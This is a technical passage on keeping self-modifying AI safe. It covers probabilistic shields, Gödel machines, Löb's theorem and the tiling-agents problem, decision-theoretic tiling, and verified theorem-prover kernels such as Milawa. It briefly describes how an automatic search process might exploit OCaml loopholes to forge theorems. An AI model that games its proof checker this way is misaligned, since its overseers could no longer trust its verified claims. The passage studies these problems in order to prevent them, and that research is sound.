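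Koenighofer and colleagues call an action safe if, after taking it, the agent can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below ε. The horizon h might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Without a horizon, even a tiny risk at every step would eventually make reaching an unsafe state nearly certain.

An algorithm computes these probabilities backwards from the end of the horizon. For each action, it averages the risks of the possible next states, weighted by their likelihood, and assumes the agent will take the least risky action from then on.

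That assumption can fail. Suppose that one action carries no risk, another carries an 8% risk, and ε is 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could avoid it afterwards. An agent that takes the risk four times has a 28% chance of disaster, although every action passed the check. Other methods keep track of the risk already taken, but Koenighofer and colleagues note that they are harder to compute and tend to be more restrictive. These methods block later actions because of earlier risks, even when nothing went wrong.

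In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivers a package between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind pushes it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. With the threshold ε set to 0, the drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned less reward. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more than it did with no shield or with the strictest shield, although it had some collisions during training. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions.

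Koenighofer and colleagues suggest that a shield could relax the threshold as the agent becomes more proficient. For an agent that rewrites itself, the guarantee would then depend on the controller. A threshold relaxed because the current controller performed well should not carry over to its successor.

Software is making shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that generates the model from a simulated grid world, computes the shield and removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices. In a world with lava, thresholds of 1% and 0.1% made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava. In another, the shield was computed for a pursuer that makes the worst possible moves, so the agent could concentrate on its task. The toolkit can obtain its model from the simulator's rules, but a model of a real water tank would have to come from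 another source.

### Shields that adapt to a wrong model

If someone connects a second inlet to the tank without updating the shield, a monitor can detect the level rising by 3 litres in one step. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a shield that responds to such observations. Its specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must provide if those assumptions hold. When an observation contradicts an assumption, the method repairs the specification using a form of machine learning that produces logical rules, then computes a new shield.

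Repairing a shield built on a false assumption can restore useful behaviour as well as safety, because such a shield may block harmless actions or prevent the agent from ever finishing its task. But if the repair changes the shield's guarantees and not just its assumptions, the new shield may enforce something different from what its designers intended.

A repair can also come too late. Suppose the old shield lets the controller open the valve at 94, and the level jumps to 97 in the first step. The jump is evidence of the second inlet, but the valve must stay open for two more steps, and the level could reach 103. Even if the system computes a new shield immediately, it may have to either allow an overflow or close the valve too soon.

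*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a narrower kind of error. The method assumes that the environment does not change and that the agent knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It estimates these probabilities from experience and updates the shield and controller together. For the tank, it could learn how often an open valve raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres, but it could not discover a rise of 3 if the model did not list one as possible. While the shield is still changing, the convergence argument for a fixed shield does not apply here either.

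A more cautious approach includes the uncertainty in the proof from the start. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) lets a proof contain unknown quantities, which the agent can estimate while it runs. The shield protects any agent, whether or not it learns, as long as the proof covers the real environment.

For the tank, let r be the greatest possible rise per step while the valve is open. Opening the valve is safe when the level is at or below 100 − 3r. If engineers know only that r lies between 2 and 3, the shield starts with a threshold of 91. It can raise the threshold to 94 if the agent establishes that r is 2. The lower starting threshold makes the tank less efficient at first, but a second inlet does not cause an overflow. An inlet that could add 4 litres per step would still invalidate the proof. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer outlines a related approach, developed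 with Fulton, that handles uncertainty by using several models.

The agent needs good evidence before it relaxes the threshold. A thousand rises of at most 2 litres do not rule out a rise of 3 litres, particularly if the second inlet opens only occasionally. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore treats safety with a learned model as provable only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

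## Requiring a proof before every self-rewrite

A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that approves changes, but only after the running version has proved that the change is worth making. A shield, by contrast, can protect a system that rewrites itself because the shield stays fixed. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it. Moser and colleagues classify it as a proof-carrying gate. Unlike the host in proof-carrying code, a Gödel machine has to find the proof as well as check it. It also has to prove that a rewrite is useful, which is usually much harder than proving that a program stays within its memory.

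### The axioms and the search

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the outside world, such as a learning algorithm for the tank's valve, and a program that searches for proofs. Its software also contains the axioms from which every proof starts:

| Axioms about | What they state | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | After most instructions, the processor moves on to the next one |
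| Rewards and costs | What each input, action and computation is worth | Each kilowatt-hour costs one point |
| Environment | How the world may respond | An open valve raises the level by 0 to 2 litres per step |
| Starting state | What the memory contained at first, including the software | The original rule for the valve |
| Utility | What the machine should maximise | Total points until the tank is scrapped |

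There are also axioms for standard mathematics, such as arithmetic and probability theory. Utility is typically the expected sum of future rewards,

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the present time step, r(t) is the reward at that step and T is the last step of the machine's life. Computation has a cost, so a long search for proofs can lower the utility. The starting-state axioms describe the software that contains them, but this is not circular, because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

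The searcher runs many small programs that each try to write a proof. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying an inference rule to earlier theorems, so they cannot insert an invalid step. One instruction turns the current contents of part of memory into a theorem. This lets a proof use the result of running a program, which is sometimes the quickest way to find out what the program does.

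The searcher gives shorter programs more time by assigning each program w a probability P(w) that shrinks with its length. In phase i, it runs every program with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. If w alone would find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most roughly f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this the optimal order of complexity because the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but the factor can still be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take 10²⁰ times as long as the program alone. The machine may eventually install a faster searcher, but it must first use the original one to find a proof that justifies the change.

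Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review self-improving systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and report that practical systems modelled on the Gödel machine don't use formal proofs. For example, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical certificates instead.

### From proof to switch

Along with its proof, a proof-writing program produces a second program, called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite. The proof must end in a target theorem of the form

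u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

"Do not switch" means that the present software keeps running and keeps searching for other rewrites. The machine then takes these steps:

1. It checks that the last line of the proof is a target theorem for this switchprog.
2. It checks that enough time remains before t₁. If not, it abandons the attempt.
3. It sets a bit in memory that commits it to the switch, and waits until t₁ has passed.
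4. It hands control to switchprog, which may rewrite all of the software, including the searcher and the check itself.

Fixing t₁ in the theorem makes the proof describe the machine at the moment of the switch rather than at the end of the search. This narrows the gap between check and use.

Suppose that the tank has 1,000 hours left and that its controller uses 5 kilowatt-hours an hour. The searcher finds controller B, which uses 4. Suppose also that the axioms imply that another 100 hours of searching would turn up controller C, which uses 2. Ignoring the cost of the search itself, the options are:

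| Option | Energy used (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Keep the present controller and continue searching | 100 × 5 + 900 × 2 = 2,300 |
| Install B and delete the searcher | 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 |
| Install B and keep the searcher | 100 × 4 + 900 × 2 = 2,200 |

Deleting the searcher would save energy at first but use more over the tank's life, so the target theorem for that deletion is false. Installing B and keeping the searcher is better than waiting, so the machine may make that switch if it finds a proof.

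### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that the axioms can express, and assumes that the axioms are consistent. If the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, then switching has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the option of not switching includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If one of them were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false, and the machine would not have proved it.

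That last step works if the axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent set of axioms can include a false statement, for example that the tank's inlet pipe is narrower than it is, and the machine could then prove a false target theorem. "Global" is also relative to what this searcher could find from these axioms, so the result may be far from the best possible controller.

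The same proof is meant to cover later rewrites. Both sides of the target theorem extend to the end of the machine's life, so they include whatever the new version does later, including its own rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore holds that the machine needs no separate proofs about improving how it improves itself.

A proof that must cover later rewrites is also harder to find. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, since making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they justify are good. The machine would therefore also have to prove that its future proofs will justify good rewrites.

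### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors built on the same pattern as itself, which can approve similar successors in turn. The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A proof in T is a finite string of symbols, and numbers can encode such strings, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states:

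If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The assumption looks harmless, since it only states that P is true if T proves it. The derivation uses three standard facts about T:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses Gödel's method of constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, this method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P.

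| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | Line 1 and the first two facts |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Line 2 and the second fact |
| 4 | □L → □□L | Third fact |
| 5 | □L → □P | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □P → P | The assumption |
| 7 | □L → P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | L | Line 7 is equivalent to L |
| 9 | □L | Line 8 and the first fact |
| 10 | P | Lines 7 and 9 |

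If P is the false statement 0 = 1, line 6 amounts to "T is consistent". A theory that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### A successor with the same rule

Suppose the tank's controller gives the valve a command only after finding a proof in T that the command is safe. It considers a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Write Safe(a) for "command a cannot cause an overflow". To approve the successor, the incumbent tries to reason in T as follows:

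1. The successor's code gives command a only after finding a proof of Safe(a). So if the successor gives a, then □Safe(a).
2. Whatever T proves is true, so □Safe(a) → Safe(a).
3. So if the successor gives a, then Safe(a).

T can prove step 1 from the code. By Löb's theorem, it can prove step 2 only for commands that it can already prove safe. For example, the command "open the valve at 99 litres" can raise the level to 105 if the valve must then stay open for three steps. If T proved step 2 for this command, it would also prove the false claim that the command is safe. A sound T therefore cannot complete the argument for all commands. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

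T may well be able to prove that opening the valve at 99 litres is unsafe, but the incumbent must also show that the successor will never find a proof in T that opening it is safe. This would amount to proving that T is consistent. A more powerful theorem prover would not help, since the proof it would need does not exist in T.

The obstacle blocks one particular argument for a successor. If the successor chose its commands from a fixed table of thresholds, T could verify the table directly, as Myreen verified a compiler that rewrites its own jumps. Critics of this research have objected that engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs despite general undecidability results. That objection is fair for programs with a known structure, but less persuasive for a successor that is supposed to work out new commands by methods its predecessor cannot anticipate.

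Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found a further problem for the Gödel machine, which has to prove that switching is better than not switching. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unswitched machine could "prove" any later rewrite useful, and might by luck pick the best one possible. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. One exception is an example of Schmidhuber's in which pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, but the original program first goes through a long set-up phase that earns nothing. The machine can prove that switching is better there, because nothing the unswitched machine does later can make up for the steps it has lost.

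Real machines can search only for proofs of limited length. For any fixed limit of k symbols, T can prove "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P", because it can in principle check every string of up to k symbols. With 50 symbols to choose from and a limit of 1,000, that means about 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Versions of Löb's theorem also exist for reasoners with limited memory and time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists an open problem about these versions: if T has a k-symbol proof of □P → P, how long might the shortest proof of P be? The answer would help show how much the obstacle affects agents with realistic limits.

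### Weaker successors and postponed work

An agent can avoid the obstacle by approving only successors that use a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ together with axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the axioms added to form each theory state only that the theory below it is sound.

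An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another in the same way. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but the number is still finite, even if the numbering continues through the infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each step down also reduces what can be proved. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of whole numbers, can prove for any given height of hydra that the player always wins, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once. A stronger theory, PA plus axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, can prove it for all heights.

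The descent occurs because each rewrite also replaces the gate. An external gate that used T₁ and never changed could approve any number of controllers that act only on proofs in T₀. But that gate would permanently belong to the trusted base, so the system could no longer rewrite every part of itself.

Designers could instead give the agent an axiom stating that its own theory is right. By Löb's theorem, that makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with the procrastination paradox. An agent must ensure that somebody presses a button, but it does not matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed. Either way the button gets pressed, so doing nothing now is fine. The same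 reasoning applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot justify the delay, because it cannot assume that whatever its later self proves is true. If its fallback is to press the button, it presses it. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks this bad argument for delay as well as some good rewrites, and any way of avoiding the obstacle must still block the argument.

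### Theories that vouch for the next one

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for a sequence of theories in which each asserts the soundness of the next, so that the agent never runs out of theories. The obvious version has T₀ assert the soundness of T₁, T₁ that of T₂, and so on. This makes T₀ inconsistent, because any proof in T₀ can be renumbered into a proof in T₁, so T₀ indirectly asserts its own soundness.

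An added condition blocks the renumbering. In theory Tₙ, the proofs of Tₙ₊₁ can be trusted only if the number n does not encode a proof that set theory is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can check this condition for each n separately but can't prove that it holds for every n. The result is an infinite sequence of consistent theories, but T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n and therefore that set theory is inconsistent, a conclusion few mathematicians would want an agent to rely on.

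Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown whole number k to the theory. If k is greater than zero and the successor proves a statement about k, the incumbent may conclude the same statement about k − 1. For example, if the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the incumbent may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. People outside the system can see that the argument works for arbitrarily large k, so the agent is safe for any number of steps. It is unclear what k is supposed to mean to the agent itself.

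According to Fallenstein and Soares, Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next sound, but only for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for each ℓ. If the environment is computable, "for every ℓ, the tank has not overflowed by step ℓ" has this form, as do many other safety properties. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of utility also have this form if later rewards count for less and less.

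The requirement that somebody eventually presses the button is a liveness property and does not have this form. The result therefore permits endless rewrites for an important class of requirements without directly permitting endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares still consider it a partial solution.

### Approving the rule and not its conclusions

In a discussion of the 2013 paper, a commenter suggested that the incumbent could check only that the successor will not act without a proof in T and will not create a successor that lacks the same restriction. The incumbent would not need to prove that the successor's actions are safe. Both conditions are facts about the successor's code, so T may be able to prove them without assuming that T is right.

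*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by a user called cousin_it, describes a toy problem that is useful for testing this idea. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, somebody either offers a program X some chocolate or shows it the code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it takes the chocolate, every successor it accepts takes the chocolate, every successor they accept does too, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. All of the following programs take the chocolate:

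| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| Y has the same code as X | X is a winner but accepts only exact copies |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | X is a winner but does not accept itself |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | X accepts every program, including losers |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | X is a winner and accepts itself |
| PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | X is a winner and accepts itself |

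The third rule fails because of Löb's theorem. Let S be "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". If PA proves S, then X accepts Y, and a winner accepts only winners, so S is true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, whatever Y does.

In the fourth rule, losing in one step means refusing the chocolate, losing in two steps means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. X can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no accepted Y can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps, and the argument continues in the same way.

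The last rule is closest to the commenter's suggestion. A proof in PA only has to compare which programs X and Y accept, without establishing that those programs are good. People who believe PA is sound can then conclude that the whole chain takes the chocolate.

This is a reasonable answer for engineers who want to preserve one fixed rule. The drawback, which the commenter also raised, is that successors cannot improve their logic. A successor that searched for proofs in a stronger theory might accept programs that X would reject. Every successor would also inherit any false axiom in T. And if the system must prove a target theorem about utility, as the Gödel machine must, proving that the successor follows the same rule is not enough.

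### Checking each successor when it arrives

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to the rule that accepts Y if there is a proof that Y is a winner. To accept itself under that rule, X would need a proof now that every proof it might ever find, of whatever length, will be right. Payor requires only that whenever a successor arrives, a proof about that successor will exist at that time. The new definition is:

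X is good if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good.

The definition of "good" refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", so it is legitimate by the same method that produced the sentence L. Now let X take the chocolate and accept Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. To accept itself, X needs a proof in T that X takes the chocolate, which is true by construction, and that "if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good", which is trivial. X therefore accepts itself.

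X also accepts the program that uses the old rule and every program that the old rule accepts. But it rejects some programs that look equally trustworthy. For example, *Working through a small tiling result* describes a program that accepts Y after proving that a proof of Y's goodness exists. X cannot accept this program, because accepting it would again require trusting T's proofs about proofs. Payor calls the solution brittle and credits the underlying idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

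The incumbent can therefore accept a successor without trusting all future proofs at once, but anyone who relies on the chain must still trust them all at once. If T is sound, the proof about the first successor is true, so that successor takes the chocolate and accepts only programs with proofs of their own. Those proofs are also true, and so on down the chain. X itself never proves that the whole chain takes the chocolate.

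The method also depends on a requirement that each program can meet immediately. If a good program could instead pass the chocolate to a successor that T proves good, a program that always passed it to itself would be good exactly if T proved it good. By Löb's theorem, T would prove this, and the procrastination paradox would return because nobody would ever take the chocolate.

### Expected utility in place of proof

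Löb's theorem concerns proofs, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to study whether an agent that maximises expected utility would ever strictly prefer an action that changes its own controller. If not, the agent's way of making decisions tiles.

Some agents would prefer to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay once it sees heads. Before the toss, however, it would gain $45 on average by rewriting itself to pay on heads.

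Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. For an observation o, the version called UDT 1.0 chooses the action a that maximises

E(u | my response to o is a),

using the agent's original probabilities. UDT 1.1 chooses responses to all possible observations at once.

For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues' proof needs one assumption, which they call fairness. It says that utility depends only on the agent's outward behavior, and not on whether the agent modifies itself to produce that behavior. Any self-modifying controller then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out every future response,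 so no earlier version has to trust a later one. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which allows for successors whose exact choices the current agent cannot predict.

UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, so it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice will be red with probability q, red is worth 5q dollars and green 10(1 − q), so it picks red when q is above two thirds. Such an agent would gain by rewriting its other response to green. A tiling theorem has to assume that such cases don't occur.

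The main theorem for UDT 1.0 has five assumptions. Suppose that at noon the tank's controller could rewrite its own response to a midnight reading:

| Assumption | Meaning for the tank |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | The rewrite changes one response, the one at midnight, and cannot force further rewrites |
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewriting the midnight response is worth the same as already having that response and only pretending to rewrite it |
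| Faith in joint argmax | Leaving midnight to the agent's own search for the best pair of actions is worth at least as much as fixing the best pair now |
| Action coordination | The best midnight action on its own is also the one that goes with the best noon action |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | At noon, the agent is certain that it will maximise expected utility at midnight, though it may not know which action that will be |

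From these assumptions, Demski and colleagues derive that a rewrite is never worth more than the best ordinary action at noon. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as some noon action combined with a fixed midnight response, and the best such pair is worth at least as much. By faith in joint argmax, the agent loses nothing by leaving the midnight part to its own search. The last two assumptions imply that its normal rule will make the same choice at midnight, so the agent did not need to commit to that choice at noon.

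The result meets the Vingean principle in that the agent does not need to know its midnight action. But faith in joint argmax requires the agent to value that action at least as highly as if it did know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal follow-up, loosens the assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, no rewrite looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. For the apparent advantage of rewriting to disappear as the agent learns, ε must shrink towards zero for every response that a rewrite could change.

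The agent must also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest making the argument rigorous within a framework that Christiano and colleagues proposed for such reasoning in 2013, although no computer could run that framework. Fallenstein and Soares report that the framework is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. Replacing proof with probability therefore removes Löb's theorem from the argument but leaves some problems with self-reference.

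The theorem also addresses a different problem from the Gödel machine's. It gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to change how it decides, which could help preserve an existing safeguard but does not help a gate identify improvements. The model includes no penalty for time spent thinking, so a successor that made the same choices in half the time would count as no better.

Demski and colleagues expect they can relax the limit of one changed response per rewrite, but not remove it entirely for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

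## Changing the search, the inference rules or the checker

A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, so it has to rely on conclusions that its successors have not reached yet, and Löb's theorem makes that reliance hard to justify. A reasoner with a fixed proof checker has an easier task, because it can change how it searches for proofs without proving that the new search works well. The checker still examines whatever the search finds. The reasoner can also replace the checker if it first proves that the new one accepts only conclusions that could have been proved under the old one.

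### A fixed kernel under a changing search

Edinburgh LCF, a theorem prover from around 1977, let its users write their own programs for finding proofs. *Designing a Theorem Prover* describes how LCF kept those programs from producing false theorems. Every theorem has the data type thm, and only the logic's inference rules can create an object of that type. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The programming language checks the type of all data, so a program cannot declare something a thm without using the rules.

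The code that implements these rules is called the kernel. Later provers such as HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle use the same design. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) reports that HOL Light's kernel has only about 400 lines of code.

Users usually work backwards from the statement they want to prove, called the goal. A tactic is a function that reduces a goal to simpler subgoals. Once the user has solved every subgoal, the kernel applies the corresponding inference rules forwards to create the theorem.

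Suppose the goal is to prove that the water in the tank never rises above 100 litres. A tactic for induction produces two subgoals: the level is at most 100 at the start, and if it is at most 100 at one reading, it is at most 100 at the next. Somebody then rewrites the tactic to make it faster and accidentally drops the second subgoal. The search appears to succeed much sooner, but the kernel's induction rule needs two theorems and receives one, so it returns an error. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) notes that bugs in the tools around Isabelle's kernel can cause error messages but not false theorems.

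Inference control can therefore change freely. Even if a language model rewrote the tactics every night, each theorem would still follow from the axioms. But a faulty tactic could prove the wrong theorem, for example that the tank will not overflow today when the goal was that it never will, so the program that uses the theorem has to compare it with the goal.

The kernel also depends on the programming language to keep other code out. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two loopholes in OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. One, called object magic, defeats the type system. The other lets a program edit the text inside an existing theorem, so it states something nobody proved. People who want correct proofs have little reason to use these loopholes, but an automatic process that keeps whatever edit produces the most theorems might well find them. An operator who lets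 such a process rewrite the search should close the loopholes first, or have a separate program check the finished proofs.

### Why a free search needs a time limit

The kernel does not prevent a new search method from failing in other ways:

- It may never finish. A rule that rewrites a + b as b + a can be applied to its own result for ever.
- It may finish too late, or run out of memory.
- It may miss theorems that the old method found. Most tactics work only on certain kinds of goal and fail on the rest.

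No gate can detect every endless search in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem. Limiting the search time at runtime is much simpler. Suppose the tank's controller must choose a command every second and needs a proof that the command is safe. A timer outside the search program stops the search after, say, 0.8 seconds and hands control to a fallback. The deadline replaces the requirement that the search eventually ends with the requirement that it ends within 0.8 seconds, which is a safety property the timer can enforce.

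A failed search in a mathematician's theorem prover only wastes time, but the tank's controller needs a fallback that someone has already verified, as in the Simplex architecture. The timer must expire early enough for the fallback to act.

### Milawa's replaceable checker

An LCF kernel has to carry out every proof in full, using only the basic rules. Milawa, a theorem prover written by Davis, can replace its proof checker with one that accepts larger steps. Its kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 define the original checker, and most of the rest process commands to define functions, check theorems and switch to a new checker.

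Before switching, the user must prove a statement called the fidelity claim, and the checker currently in use must accept the proof. Slightly simplified, the claim is:

For every x that the new checker accepts as a proof, the original checker accepts a proof p with the same conclusion.

The claim always refers to the original checker, even at the tenth switch. Small differences therefore cannot add up over a series of replacements.

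For example, the second checker can turn "A or B" into "B or A" in one step. The original checker has no such rule, but it can reach the same conclusion in three lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | Given |
| 2 | Not A, or A | Basic rule |
| 3 | B or A | From "A or B" and "not A, or C", conclude "B or C"; here C is A |

To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of "A or B" and builds the long proof of "B or A". It is then enough to prove that the function's output has the form of a proof, has the right conclusion, and passes the original checker. After that, the shortcut can be used without running the function, because the long proof is known to exist.

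Milawa can prove theorems about such functions because they are defined in its own logic. The tactics of an LCF-style prover are ordinary programs outside the logic, so the prover cannot directly prove anything about them. Milawa also accepts the definition of a recursive function only after a proof that the function terminates. A new checker therefore always finishes in principle, although it may take too long or need too much memory.

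The fidelity claim is about a definition in the logic, but the computer executes a Lisp program, so the kernel also has to ensure that the checker it runs is the one the proof is about. It does this by creating the program from the definition and by not letting users redefine the kernel's functions.

### Eleven levels

Milawa starts with the original checker, level 1, and switches checkers ten times. To illustrate the effect, Davis and Myreen generated a separate proof of one moderately difficult theorem for each level. The table gives the size of each proof in millions of pairs, the basic unit of Lisp data.

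| Level | What the checker newly accepts | Size of the proof | Time to check it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Simple steps with "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from assumed equalities | 1,049 | 3,120 |
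| 6 | Splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Splitting and tidying up goals | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Records of major rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

At level 1, the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between levels 2 and 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller, and the time to check it fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes. The level 11 checker is a theorem prover that can apply a series of tactics as a single proof step.

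The switch to level 2 was the hardest to arrange, because its fidelity claim had to be proved using only basic steps. That proof involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Proving the fidelity of level 11 directly was impractical, so Davis chose each level to make the next proof short enough. The ten switches together involve 13,563 theorems.

An untrusted program produced all these proofs. Milawa's user interface lets people skip proofs and add any axiom, which is convenient while they are working out an argument. Mistakes in the interface do no harm because the kernel checks the finished proofs.

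It is less clear that a prover needs a replaceable checker. A 1995 review by Harrison, the developer of HOL Light, found no evidence that this kind of technique had ever made an infeasible proof feasible, although it sometimes saved a lot of time. Milawa failed at level 1 partly because it stores each proof in full, whereas an LCF-style prover can discard the steps it no longer needs, so the failure is not a clear counterexample to Harrison's finding.

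### Why "nothing new" is enough

The fidelity claim avoids Löb's theorem because it compares what two checkers accept and does not mention truth. Write □₁P for "the original checker accepts some proof of P" and □₂P for the same statement about the new checker. The fidelity claim is

□₂P → □₁P, for every P.

A claim that the new checker is sound would be

□₂P → P, for every P.

Suppose the new checker also accepts all the old proofs, as Milawa's checkers do. Then □₁P implies □₂P, so the soundness claim would imply □₁P → P. By Löb's theorem, the original logic can prove this only when it can already prove P.

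The fidelity claim would be true even if the original logic were inconsistent, because the original checker would then accept a proof of every statement. Proving the claim therefore does not prove that the logic is consistent. People who trust the original checker can also trust the new one, but the proof gives anyone who doubts the original no reason to trust either. A rule in cousin_it's toy problem relies on the same comparison, since it accepts a successor only if that successor accepts nothing its predecessor would reject.

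The tradeoff is that Milawa cannot adopt a stronger logic. Its later checkers can find and check proofs far more efficiently, but every theorem they prove already had a proof at level 1. The fidelity claim also does not require a new checker to be useful. A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy the claim, but Milawa could then prove no further theorems.

### From the logic to the machine code

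Davis and Myreen used another theorem prover, HOL4, to verify Milawa. They proved that its logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that the Lisp system underneath runs the kernel correctly. Ordinary Lisp systems are far too large to verify this way, so they built a smaller one called Jitawa. It has 8,200 lines of verified machine code and compiles each new checker while Milawa is running.

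The main theorem about Milawa covers every possible input, including any series of switches. Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only statements that are true under the logic's definition of truth, so it can never prove that true equals false.

The theorem has to allow Jitawa to stop with an error because memory is limited. Jitawa also stops if a number reaches 2³⁰ or a name is longer than 254 characters. The theorem would also hold for a version that always stopped immediately, so Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through all ten switches on Jitawa. The run took five days and ended without an error.

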